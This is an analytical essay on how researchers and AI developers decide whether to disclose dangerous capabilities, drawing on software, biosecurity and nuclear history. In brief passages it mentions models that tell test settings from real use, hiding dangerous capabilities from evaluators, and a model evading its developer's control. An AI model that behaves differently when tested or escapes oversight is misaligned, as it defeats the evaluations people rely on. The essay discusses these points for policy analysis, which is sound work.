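# Disclosing dangerous capabilities: norms in dual-use research and what they ask of AI developers

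## What has to be decided when a dangerous capability is found

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and harm. Researchers sometimes find something that could protect people or endanger them, depending on who learns of it. They then have to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Software engineers, biologists, nuclear physicists and cryptographers have all faced this decision and developed norms for it. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face it too, because their models can turn out to have abilities that an attacker would want.

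In a hypothetical case, a security researcher testing the remote-login software used by several hundred hospitals discovers that an overlong username makes the server skip the password check. Anyone who knows this can read patient records. If she tells only the company that wrote the software, it can repair the flaw, but the repair may take six months, during which the hospitals will not know of the danger. If she publishes how to exploit the flaw, every hospital can switch off remote login that afternoon, but every criminal who reads her post can try to get in before they do. If she says nothing, the flaw remains for whoever finds it next. Disclosure norms are mostly advice on choosing among the many options in between.

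### Dual-use research and dangerous capabilities

*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) traces the term "dual-use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which coined it in the 1990s to show that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also have peaceful purposes. Specialists in arms control and export control still use it in roughly that narrow sense, for technology with both civilian and military uses. Elsewhere it has come to cover any technology with an acceptable intended purpose and a harmful use that its developers did not intend. The wide sense is the useful one for questions of disclosure because it includes harms with no military connection, such as a break-in to hospital records.

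The wide sense covers nearly everything. Boulanin and colleagues mention Toyota's pick-up trucks, which became the favourite vehicles of the terrorist organisation ISIS. In biology, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, accepted in 2007 that arguably most life sciences research has some potential for dual use. US officials therefore concentrated on a smaller class, "dual use research of concern". The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, gives the 2012 definition. It covers life sciences research that one can reasonably expect, on current understanding, to yield knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant and broad threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national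 security. On a natural reading, the word "directly" excludes a result that would need ten more years of invention before it hurt anyone.

American policy has since moved to a different test. Under the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the older policies in July 2026, work on a biological agent is "dangerous gain-of-function research" if it could have significant negative consequences for society and if it seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes:

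- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or vaccination against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The 2012 wording focuses on what a project gives other people, while the 2026 wording focuses on what the organism can do once the work ends. The abilities covered by the 2026 wording are *dangerous capabilities*, meaning abilities of a method, organism or AI model that could help cause large-scale harm.

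AI researchers were using the phrase "dangerous capabilities" by 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, gives offensive hacking and strong manipulation skills as examples, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) adds the design of new biochemical weapons. These examples don't specify how much harm counts as "large-scale". *California SB 53* (2025) does set figures. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion without meaningful human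 oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

The legislators excluded information that anyone could find in much the same form somewhere other than an AI model, and this exclusion matters for disclosure. NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, a set of tools from the board's 2007 framework, likewise has assessors consider whether the information is novel and whether an attacker could already get whatever else the misuse would require. So the danger of a capability depends on what attackers already have, and a model that recites a textbook adds very little to that.

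### Three things a finder can disclose

"Disclosing a capability" can mean three different acts. A finder can reveal that the capability exists, explain how to obtain it, or release the capability itself as a sample, a model or an exploit (a working program that takes advantage of a flaw). The National Institutes of Health's *Dual-Use Research* (2016) makes nearly the same division when it calls biological research dual-use if its "methodologies, materials, or results" could cause harm.

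| | That it exists | How to obtain it | The capability itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | The login software has a hole that lets strangers in | The overlong username, and why the server accepts it | A program that breaks in automatically |
| Modified virus | Researchers can make a bird-flu virus spread more easily | The mutations and the laboratory procedure | A vial of the virus |
| AI model | The model can find and exploit software flaws unaided | The training data and methods, or the instructions that bring the ability out | The model's weights, or access to the running model |

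How far apart these are depends on the field. In the hospital case they are close. A competent programmer who reads a description of the trick could probably write the exploit in an afternoon, and attackers who learn only that the login page has a hole already know where to look. Readers of a paper about a virus still need a laboratory, materials and experience. Even so, the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) traces several key US policies to the controversy over papers that described how to make H5N1 influenza more transmissible.

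A leading AI model is hard to develop but easy to copy. The recipe is of limited use to most people, because developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. But anyone who obtains the finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can copy them. A developer who lets the public download the weights cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

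A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of the weights and can cut off a customer who misuses the model. But customers can still reproduce some of the model's capabilities through *distillation*, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself produce a model that surpasses the best ones.

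### Five decisions

Whoever holds a finding has to decide what to disclose, in how much detail, to whom and when, and who should make these choices. The NSABB sorted the options by content, timing and distribution, and noted that the decision need not be a yes or a no. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, used the same three headings for AI and added questions about who decides and by what process. It helps to split "content" into what to disclose and how much detail to give, because a person can outline a method while withholding the steps that make it work.

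Deciding what to tell starts with choosing among the three columns of the table. The next decision is how much detail to give. The NSABB suggested trying to "decouple" the dangerous material from the scientifically useful part, for instance by removing technical details of an enabling technology. The board also wanted researchers to add context, such as the result's significance for public health and the safety precautions they took. It favored openness by default and restriction only in rare cases.

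A finding can be shared with everyone, nobody, or selected people who need to know. The last option is difficult because, as the board acknowledged, most scientific journals cannot limit who reads them. The board thought limits were more realistic early in a project, when health officials might need to prepare countermeasures before the result becomes widely known.

Whoever finds a dangerous capability can disclose it immediately or hold it back until a defined endpoint that everyone concerned has agreed on, a delay called an *embargo*. A sensible endpoint is a condition that lowers the risk, such as a finished repair. A delay is hard to justify if defenders can't use the time to reduce the risk. The NSABB observed that scientists share their work long before they publish it, in grant applications, departmental seminars, conference posters and project descriptions on the web. Someone who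 first thinks about disclosure when the manuscript is ready may therefore have already disclosed the finding without noticing.

The researcher in the hospital example could combine these options. On the first day she gives the software company the full method and tells the hospitals only that a serious hole exists and that they should switch off remote login. She publishes the method once the company has fixed the software, and she never releases an exploit. This plan looks reasonable, but she makes every decision alone, and a less careful person with the same finding could decide differently.

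Fields vary in who gets to decide. In federally funded American biology, the 2026 policy has the researcher assess her own proposal, a committee at her institution review it if danger seems possible, and an independent federal body make a recommendation before funding is awarded. Those steps govern whether the work happens. On publication, the U.S. government said only that journals "should consider" setting up review procedures. AI companies have mostly decided for themselves. When OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing malicious uses, some researchers supported the decision and others dismissed it as futile or as a way to create hype. Drawing on the wider debate, Whittlestone and Ovadya argued that the field needs established institutions for such decisions, partly so that laboratories cannot use the risk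 of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. That seems right, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding work for safety or for commercial advantage when it has both reasons to do so.

### Finder, maker, coordinator, defenders, public

The hospital researcher is the *finder*, and the company that wrote the login software is the *maker*, which can repair it. The hospitals' technical staff are *defenders*, who can use a warning to protect themselves or others. Patients are part of the *public*, who bear much of the harm and tend to hear about the problem last. There may also be a *coordinator*, a body that receives a report and passes it to those who can act on it. The researcher might go to a coordinator if the company ignored her, or if a dozen other companies had built the same faulty code into their products.

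Other fields fill these roles differently. A laboratory that modifies a virus is both finder and maker, but it cannot issue a repair. The defenders are vaccine developers and public health agencies, who may need years to respond. An AI company is usually both finder and maker too, and it also sells the product. Its defenders are spread among all those whom someone could attack with the model's help. The company can restrict its own model, but it cannot fix all the world's software. The hospital researcher could go over the maker's head, but an AI company that finds a dangerous capability in its own model may be the only party that knows about it.

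### How a frontier developer comes by such a finding

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. California defines the term by the amount of computation used. A frontier developer there is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later modifications. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days of continuous work to perform that many. California places additional duties on frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

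To train a model, developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet and filter them. In *pre-training* they run these through a network of connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) to reduce the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In *post-training* they refine the model, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and test it repeatedly until it meets their specifications. They then add other software, such as a chat interface, web access and filters that block harmful requests.

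Developers don't write a model's abilities in by hand, and new ones sometimes emerge unpredictably. A developer who wants a model that writes good code will tend to get one that can also help write malicious code. Developers therefore have to look for dangerous capabilities, and *Frontier AI Regulation* recommended in 2023 that they test for them during training and immediately after it. Testers choose an unwanted behaviour and try various ways of getting the model to produce it, and if they succeed, the model has the capability.

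If testers fail to elicit a dangerous capability, they have learned much less, since they may have tried the wrong things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. It adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go undetected. The hospital researcher can prove her flaw by logging in, but a developer often has only a suspicion that it cannot dismiss. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A norm written for proven flaws needs some adjustment to cover capabilities that a developer cannot rule out.

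The developer also has to decide how widely to release the model. It can publish the weights (*open-weight*), keep the weights and sell access (*closed-weight*), offer the model or some of its abilities only to selected users (*restricted release*), or use the model only inside the company. After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and updates it. California requires developers to publish a transparency report on a new frontier model before or when they deploy it. It defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, except for third parties who mainly develop or evaluate it. A model used only inside the company therefore does not require this report, but large developers must regularly send state officials confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

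Frontier developers face a decision that older fields have long practice in making, but from an unusual position. What would they have to do to follow the existing norms, and where do those norms no longer fit their situation? Some of these companies also warn that the technology may end in catastrophe. Can a company coherently say that while speeding the technology up? Outsiders often have little more than the company's word for what it found and what it will do about it, so what would make its promises credible?

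## When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

A true report about the hospital login software could let criminals in, while a false one would only waste people's time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Its examples range from thermonuclear blueprints to film spoilers, and three of the hazards it lists matter most for dangerous capabilities.

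A *data hazard* lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* lies in a general idea, even without the details. A well-prepared team may need only the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission, and once one test succeeds, every other team knows the attempt is worth making. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, so a government that talks constantly about viral attacks may be showing him where to look.

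The NSABB's advice to remove technical details from a paper therefore deals with only part of the problem. Removing them reduces the data hazard, but readers still learn the idea, and a conspicuous gap in the methods section may attract interest from people who would misuse the work.

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) give two historical cases in which attention to biological weapons caused harm that did not depend on anyone publishing a method. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that those powers thought the weapons were useful, developed its own, and used them in the Second World War. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioterror programme.

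Lewis and colleagues argue that information, more than physical samples, is increasingly biology's main security concern, and that nobody can divide it cleanly into safe and dangerous. For example, knowing how a common drug works could help someone adapt a pathogen to resist it. Like the NSABB, they judge a finding partly by how much it adds to what is already available. Many attacks need several pieces of knowledge, so a single piece is less dangerous while many others are missing. The piece that is hardest to find is the most dangerous to publish, and it may be a laboratory technique with many uses rather than an experimental result. The danger also changes over time, since a published genome becomes more useful to an attacker as building a virus from its sequence gets cheaper.

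### What decides the balance

Defenders read publications too, so an information hazard alone doesn't settle whether to publish. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out what determines whether attackers or defenders gain more. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, in which OpenAI and its critics both borrowed arguments from computer security. They doubted that those arguments hold in every field.

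The effect of publishing depends partly on whether each side would have found the knowledge anyway. Attackers gain little from publication if they would have discovered the method themselves or got it from other attackers. Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe exclude that consideration because they think a researcher should choose the policy she would want the whole field to follow. Defenders may also know about the weakness already. Warning them helps a lot if it is one of many hidden weaknesses, but very little if the technology can be misused in only one, obvious way.

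Publication helps most the people who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not capable enough to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this range depends on what is disclosed. A scientific insight mainly helps strong groups that had narrowly missed it, working code helps weaker ones, and a trained model's weights help those who could not afford the training. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated ones, it may be safe to share a finding that is easy to rediscover. If there are many unskilled attackers, publishing even an easy insight may give most of them something they would never have found alone.

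Knowledge meant to help defenders can also help attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, partly to train a detector. When they used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of the detector could do the same.

Whether publishing a weakness helps defenders depends partly on whether they can fix it. A small change is sometimes enough, but some weaknesses are part of how the system works. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He wrote that there was no simple or completely effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys. Disclosure also does more good if it brings many new people to work on a fix.

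Publishing a flaw helps attackers more when the fix spreads slowly. The owner of a website can repair it for all its users at once, but replacing master-key locks means sending someone to every building that has them. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible for publishing, and on this factor they had a point. He came from computer security, where fixes are easier to distribute.

### A worked example

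Suppose a group has found a method of attack and is deciding whether to publish it. The probability of an attack that nothing stops is the probability that attackers have the method times the probability that their target is unprotected. This assumes that attackers use any method they have and that the two events are independent. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Attackers have the method | Defenders are protected | Unprotected attack |
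|---|---|---|---|
| Not published | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| Published, and a good patch spreads | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Published, and little protection follows | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |

In both of the lower rows, publication makes attackers four times as likely to have the method. With the good patch, the risk still falls by more than half. Without it, the risk more than triples. Publishing breaks even when the probability of protection is 0.775, since 0.8 × 0.225 = 0.18. Protection therefore has to improve a lot before publishing reduces the risk, and an improvement from 0.1 to only 0.5 would increase it.

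The answer also depends heavily on what attackers knew beforehand. If there were a 0.7 probability that they already had the method, the risk before publication would be 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Publishing with hardly any protection would then raise the risk only to 0.64.

The table leaves out the time a fix takes to arrive. If attackers learn the method on the day of publication, when only a tenth of targets are protected, the risk that day is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI has changed in the search for software flaws, cites a measurement in which automatic updates patched half of 8.4 million vulnerable machines within 27 days. If the unprotected share kept halving at that rate, the risk would take 54 days to fall back to its pre-publication level of 0.18 and about 86 days to reach 0.08. Publishing would therefore increase the risk for nearly two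 months, even if the patch came out the same day. Publishing before the patch exists would add the time needed to write it, which is why software researchers usually give the maker a deadline to fix the flaw before they publish.

### Why software and pathogens get opposite answers

Software often resembles the middle row of the table. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users can get it over the internet. Having a patch ready has also become normal. *X.js* (2026) examined security advisories for Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript programs, and found that the share with no recorded patch fell from 70% in the years up to 2018 to 6% in 2026.

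Some evidence suggests that publishing many more flaws under these conditions does not necessarily lead to more attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) found that these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. Compared with other large non-Chinese firms, the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. These findings cover flaws that the firms mostly found and fixed themselves, and Mosk notes that a vendor's fix does not show whether users installed it. Mosk also cites earlier work that found attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude once it is public.

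Software is not always so favourable, though. Lbath and colleagues report an estimate by Verizon that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025. If that were the probability of protection in the example, publishing would give a risk of about 0.59. It is also unclear how often attackers would have found a flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe thought they were likely to, but by one estimate in the review, other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws in a year. Yet of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their public record, 24 to 30% in each year from 2022 to 2026 were on the list by the day the record appeared. These figures are compatible because the second covers only flaws that attackers chose to use. Attackers probably won't find the average secret flaw for a while, but someone who discovers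 a flaw cannot easily tell whether they will find that one sooner.

Publishing research on pathogens more often favours attackers. A paper on making a virus more dangerous gives defenders little if they cannot build a countermeasure, and some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. Nuclear engineering is an even clearer case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but does not help its neighbours build better shelters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

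Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, suggests that a countdown to publication might suit an ordinary bug in this software, provided that the developers can distribute a patch in time. A countdown may be inappropriate for a flaw in the same software that would let a customer get a dangerous order past the check, because that flaw may take far longer to repair or be impossible to repair. How someone discloses a flaw should therefore depend on what it gives access to, even if the same person could find both kinds with the same tools.

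Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively placed much AI research closer to the pathogens. They thought publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, because misuse of AI often exploits social habits. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. A software update can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

Now that AI models find software flaws, publishing a flaw needs to be judged separately from publishing the model that found it. If a model discovers a flaw in a hospital's login page, publishing the flaw after it is repaired is an ordinary software disclosure. Publishing the model is different because it can find flaws in other software, and no single patch fixes all of those.

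### Where the calculation is weak

In practice, a researcher has to estimate these probabilities. If she knows every number in the example except the probability that the good patch will arrive, publishing lowers the expected risk only if she is more than about 82% confident that it will, because the loss if she is wrong (0.46) is much larger than the gain if she is right (0.10). Lewis and colleagues make the same point more generally: uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. This reasoning holds for severe harms, but it can be taken too far, because a researcher who tries hard enough can imagine a catastrophic use for almost any result.

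More elaborate models don't remove the difficulty. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compared four ways of releasing a dual-use AI model under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control came out best in 7.7% of combinations when the inputs varied over narrow ranges and in 32.3% when they varied over wide ones. Commey chose the ranges. A calculation like this is useful for finding which assumption a disagreement depends on, but its output is not a measurement.

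Shevlane and Dafoe's factors can describe a whole field, but a researcher who applies them to her own paper considers it in isolation, although defenders have other flaws to fix too. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models organisations that can repair only a limited number of flaws at a time, and in the model a growing backlog leaves them exposed to attack. Lbath and colleagues found something similar in the records of programs that search other people's software for flaws. Maintainers fixed 5 to 26% of the reports that arrived in bulk, but 58 to 94% of those from programs that selected what they sent. The programs differ in other ways, so volume may not explain the whole gap. Still, if a hundred finders each assume a 0.9 chance of a patch, they could easily all be too optimistic, because their reports compete for the same limited capacity to make repairs.

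Refusing to publish can also reveal information. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. An adversary who sees someone concealing an idea may infer that it is valuable. Lewis and colleagues add that a public quarrel over whether to suppress a result shows attackers which approaches experts fear most, and gives people who want notoriety a reason to produce more such results. Suppose that, in the example, a public refusal raises the attackers' chance of getting the method from 0.2 to 0.3. The risk of staying silent then rises from 0.18 to 0.27, and publishing becomes the better choice if its probability of protection is only about 0.66. Deciding quietly before the work begins avoids most of this added risk, but the decision also escapes scrutiny.

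### The case for openness

Secrecy can prevent people from finding out whether a danger is real. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They withheld its genetic sequence, with the journal's agreement, because no antitoxin was available. This sharply reduced the number of groups that could work on a treatment, and it prolonged the uncertainty about how dangerous the toxin was. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, they found that the toxin was less different from known types than first reported and that existing antitoxins did work against it. Lewis and colleagues conclude that wider disclosure may have done more good than harm.

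People who don't know of a danger can also cause it by accident. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding one immune-system gene to the mousepox virus allowed it to kill vaccinated mice. The fear was that someone would do the same to smallpox. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise put such a gene into a contagious virus without realising what it could do. The paper also prompted work on smallpox drugs, since it suggested that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

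Withholding a capability delays only those who can't get it another way, and Commey points out that these may be mainly defenders. A state agency can steal a model or buy access to a substitute, while a volunteer who maintains free software probably can't. In Commey's model, the chance that a group still lacks a substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the rate at which it acquires one. If attackers need six months on average (λ = 2) and defenders need two years (λ = 0.5), then after one year of withholding about 14% of the attackers would still lack a substitute, compared with 61% of the defenders. An open release would therefore have made a difference to a much larger share of the defenders.

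This is a serious objection to restriction, and people who talk of "keeping it from bad actors" tend to overlook it. But it applies only to attackers who can expect to get a substitute. Small-time criminals who can't expect one gain nearly the full capability from a release. The result also reverses if defenders are the faster group.

Secrecy can also be a source of power, and it has often served the people who keep the secrets. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that access to secrets brings status inside a secretive organisation, which gives insiders their own reasons to believe that publication endangers the nation. Kantrowitz argued that a country that is open in peacetime will end up stronger, even in purely military terms. Shevlane and Dafoe, who are inclined to caution about AI, acknowledge that openness lets outsiders see some of what laboratories do and hold them to account.

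The offence-defence calculation leaves out the benefits of science. Shevlane and Dafoe do not count economic growth, better lives, international cooperation or civilian control over research, so they warn that their framework should be only one input to a decision. A disclosure that slightly increases misuse can easily be worth making for its other benefits. Bostrom thinks societies may invest too little in producing and spreading information, even after counting all its hazards, and that ignorance may often be more dangerous than knowledge.

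Research into attacks can help defenders, who can't prepare for weaknesses they don't know about. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field rewards papers on attacks too heavily, but accepts that such work can reasonably dominate where researchers don't yet understand the main threats.

Norms of openness are fragile because each convenient exception researchers allow themselves makes the next easier to excuse. Bostrom calls this a *norm hazard* and suggests it may be the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry. The argument is odd because it defends openness by pointing to an information hazard, but it explains why someone might oppose withholding even a result she agrees is dangerous.

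Together these arguments justify a strong presumption in favour of publishing. They are weakest where the harm could be enormous and no defence is in sight, because neither scientific benefits nor better scrutiny can make up for an unstoppable pandemic. Lewis and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own cases. The worst plausible use of the botulinum toxin was as a new terrorist weapon, which favoured at least limited disclosure. A vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, so publishing the mousepox result required much stronger reasons.

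Researchers can preserve much of the openness worth protecting without publishing a usable method. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a four-level ladder of disclosure that separates openness about evidence from openness about capability. At one level, researchers share weights, prompts or test records only with vetted outsiders who can repeat the work. At another, they publicly register that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen. The paper compares this to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side-effect data but keep the manufacturing recipe secret.

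## Why one dissenter can decide for everyone

So far the hospital researcher has weighed her decision as if only she could make it. If ten people have found the flaw and nine think publishing is too dangerous, the tenth can still publish, and the other nine's restraint achieves nothing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several people can do something alone, and each acts on her own judgement, somebody will do it more often than would be best, even if they all care only about the common good. For instance, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 one landowner did, because he thought a few would do little harm.

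### The arithmetic

Suppose that *N* people independently make the same finding and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a probability *p* of wrongly concluding the opposite, so each stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. All of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each of ten finders has a 10% chance of mistakenly publishing (*p* = 0.1), the chance that all stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so someone publishes about 65% of the time. With twenty finders, the figure is 88%. To reduce the risk for ten finders to 10%, each would have to make that mistake only about 1% of the time.

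*p* depends on how harmful publication would be. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each person's estimate is the true value of publishing plus a random error, and she publishes if her estimate is above zero. Few people will misjudge a disastrous publication, but somebody will nearly always misjudge a mildly harmful one. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of getting it wrong, and with four people the chance of publication is about 50%. The average estimate of a large group may be very good, but the outcome depends on its most optimistic member. Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner has often paid too much because the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the most.

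The formula assumes that the finders' errors are independent. If all ten would make the same mistake because they rely on the same faulty evidence, the chance of publication is only 10%, the same as for a single finder. Real finders read many of the same papers, so the true figure is probably between 10% and the formula's result.

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action. If publishing a useful result requires the consent of ten people, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, someone will block it 65% of the time. Requiring everyone's agreement would therefore replace a bias towards publishing with a bias against it.

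### Pooling judgement, deferring and voting

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. The obvious first step is for the finders to share their evidence and reasoning, but they may not know who the others are, and telling them may itself be the disclosure in dispute. People also often disagree even after hearing all the same arguments.

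A finder who cannot talk to the others can correct her own estimate. Her decision matters only if everyone else has chosen silence, so she should judge her estimate as if it were the highest in the group. In one version of the model, a lone finder should publish if her estimate is above zero, but each of two finders should require at least 0.54, and each of four should require at least 1. With four finders, the higher threshold cuts the chance of publishing a finding with a true value of −1 from about 50% to 9%, while a finding with a true value of +1 is still published 94% of the time. However, the finder has to guess how many others there are, and few people can put a number on the value of a publication.

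A finder can also keep her own opinion but let the group decide what to do, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow an existing law or custom, or hold a vote. If ten finders each have a 10% chance of being wrong, a majority will wrongly favour publication about once in 7,000 cases. Even letting the tallest finder decide would reduce the risk of wrongful publication from 65%, when each acts alone, to 10%. If they can't vote, each finder can imagine how a vote would go and act on the result.

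It is less clear who should vote. Counting only those able to publish leaves out the people publication would affect. It also leaves out researchers who could have made the discovery but abandoned the work because they thought it too dangerous, which tilts the vote towards publication.

### When the dissenter is right

Voting protects a group from one member's mistake, but not from a mistake that most members share. Suppose publishing would do good, but each of ten finders has only a 30% chance of recognizing this. At least one would publish 97% of the time if they acted alone, while a majority would approve publication only about 5% of the time if they voted.

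Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to those documents presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed an imaginary vote among them. More generally, they admit it is "not at all clear" that the principle would have improved history, given how much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* partly bases its case for acting alone on this admission.

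They reply that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also think that a strong habit of deferring to authority may once have offset the curse but has weakened in modern science, which rewards originality. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may still conform enough by instinct, in which case a conscious rule would make them too timid.

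This objection is a good reason not to apply the principle everywhere. It has less force for dangerous technical findings, because a dissenter who waits can usually publish later, but publication can't be undone. Deferring can still do serious harm through delay, for example when defenders need the information now.

### Fission, 1939 and 1940

In December 1938 scientists discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how a few physicists tried to keep the research from Nazi Germany. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they reached an agreement. Enrico Fermi,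 the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered the same idea with "Nuts!" No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's group published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

By then Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. After German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to keep quiet. Fermi thought secrecy was wrong but agreed to abide by the majority, and he asked *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. Szilard's circle then sent the physicists in Paris a more detailed plan. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists, a rival group in Washington and Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate, although Bohr doubted the plan would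 work.

Joliot refused because he believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. He also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees, and he needed to publish first to win funding for nuclear power. A mistaken American news release had made it look as if the main discovery was already public. In April his group published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The Columbia group gave up and published too. The French estimate prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began supporting research on nuclear energy.

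The French thought that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, but Weart found only one other group, at Columbia, doing a similar experiment. There may have been others, since Bostrom and colleagues mention that the physicist Joseph Rotblat made the same discovery in 1939 and at first told nobody. Still, a very small group was enough for the plan to fail. Joliot overestimated the number of competitors, which made his own silence look pointless. He also had something to gain from publishing, so the case doesn't fit the model as well, because the model assumes that everyone is impartial.

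Secrecy worked better in 1940. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor that February. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it absorbs very few. Carbon, in the form of graphite, could therefore serve as a reactor's *moderator*, the material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but he withheld it after George Pegram, a respected senior colleague, asked him too.

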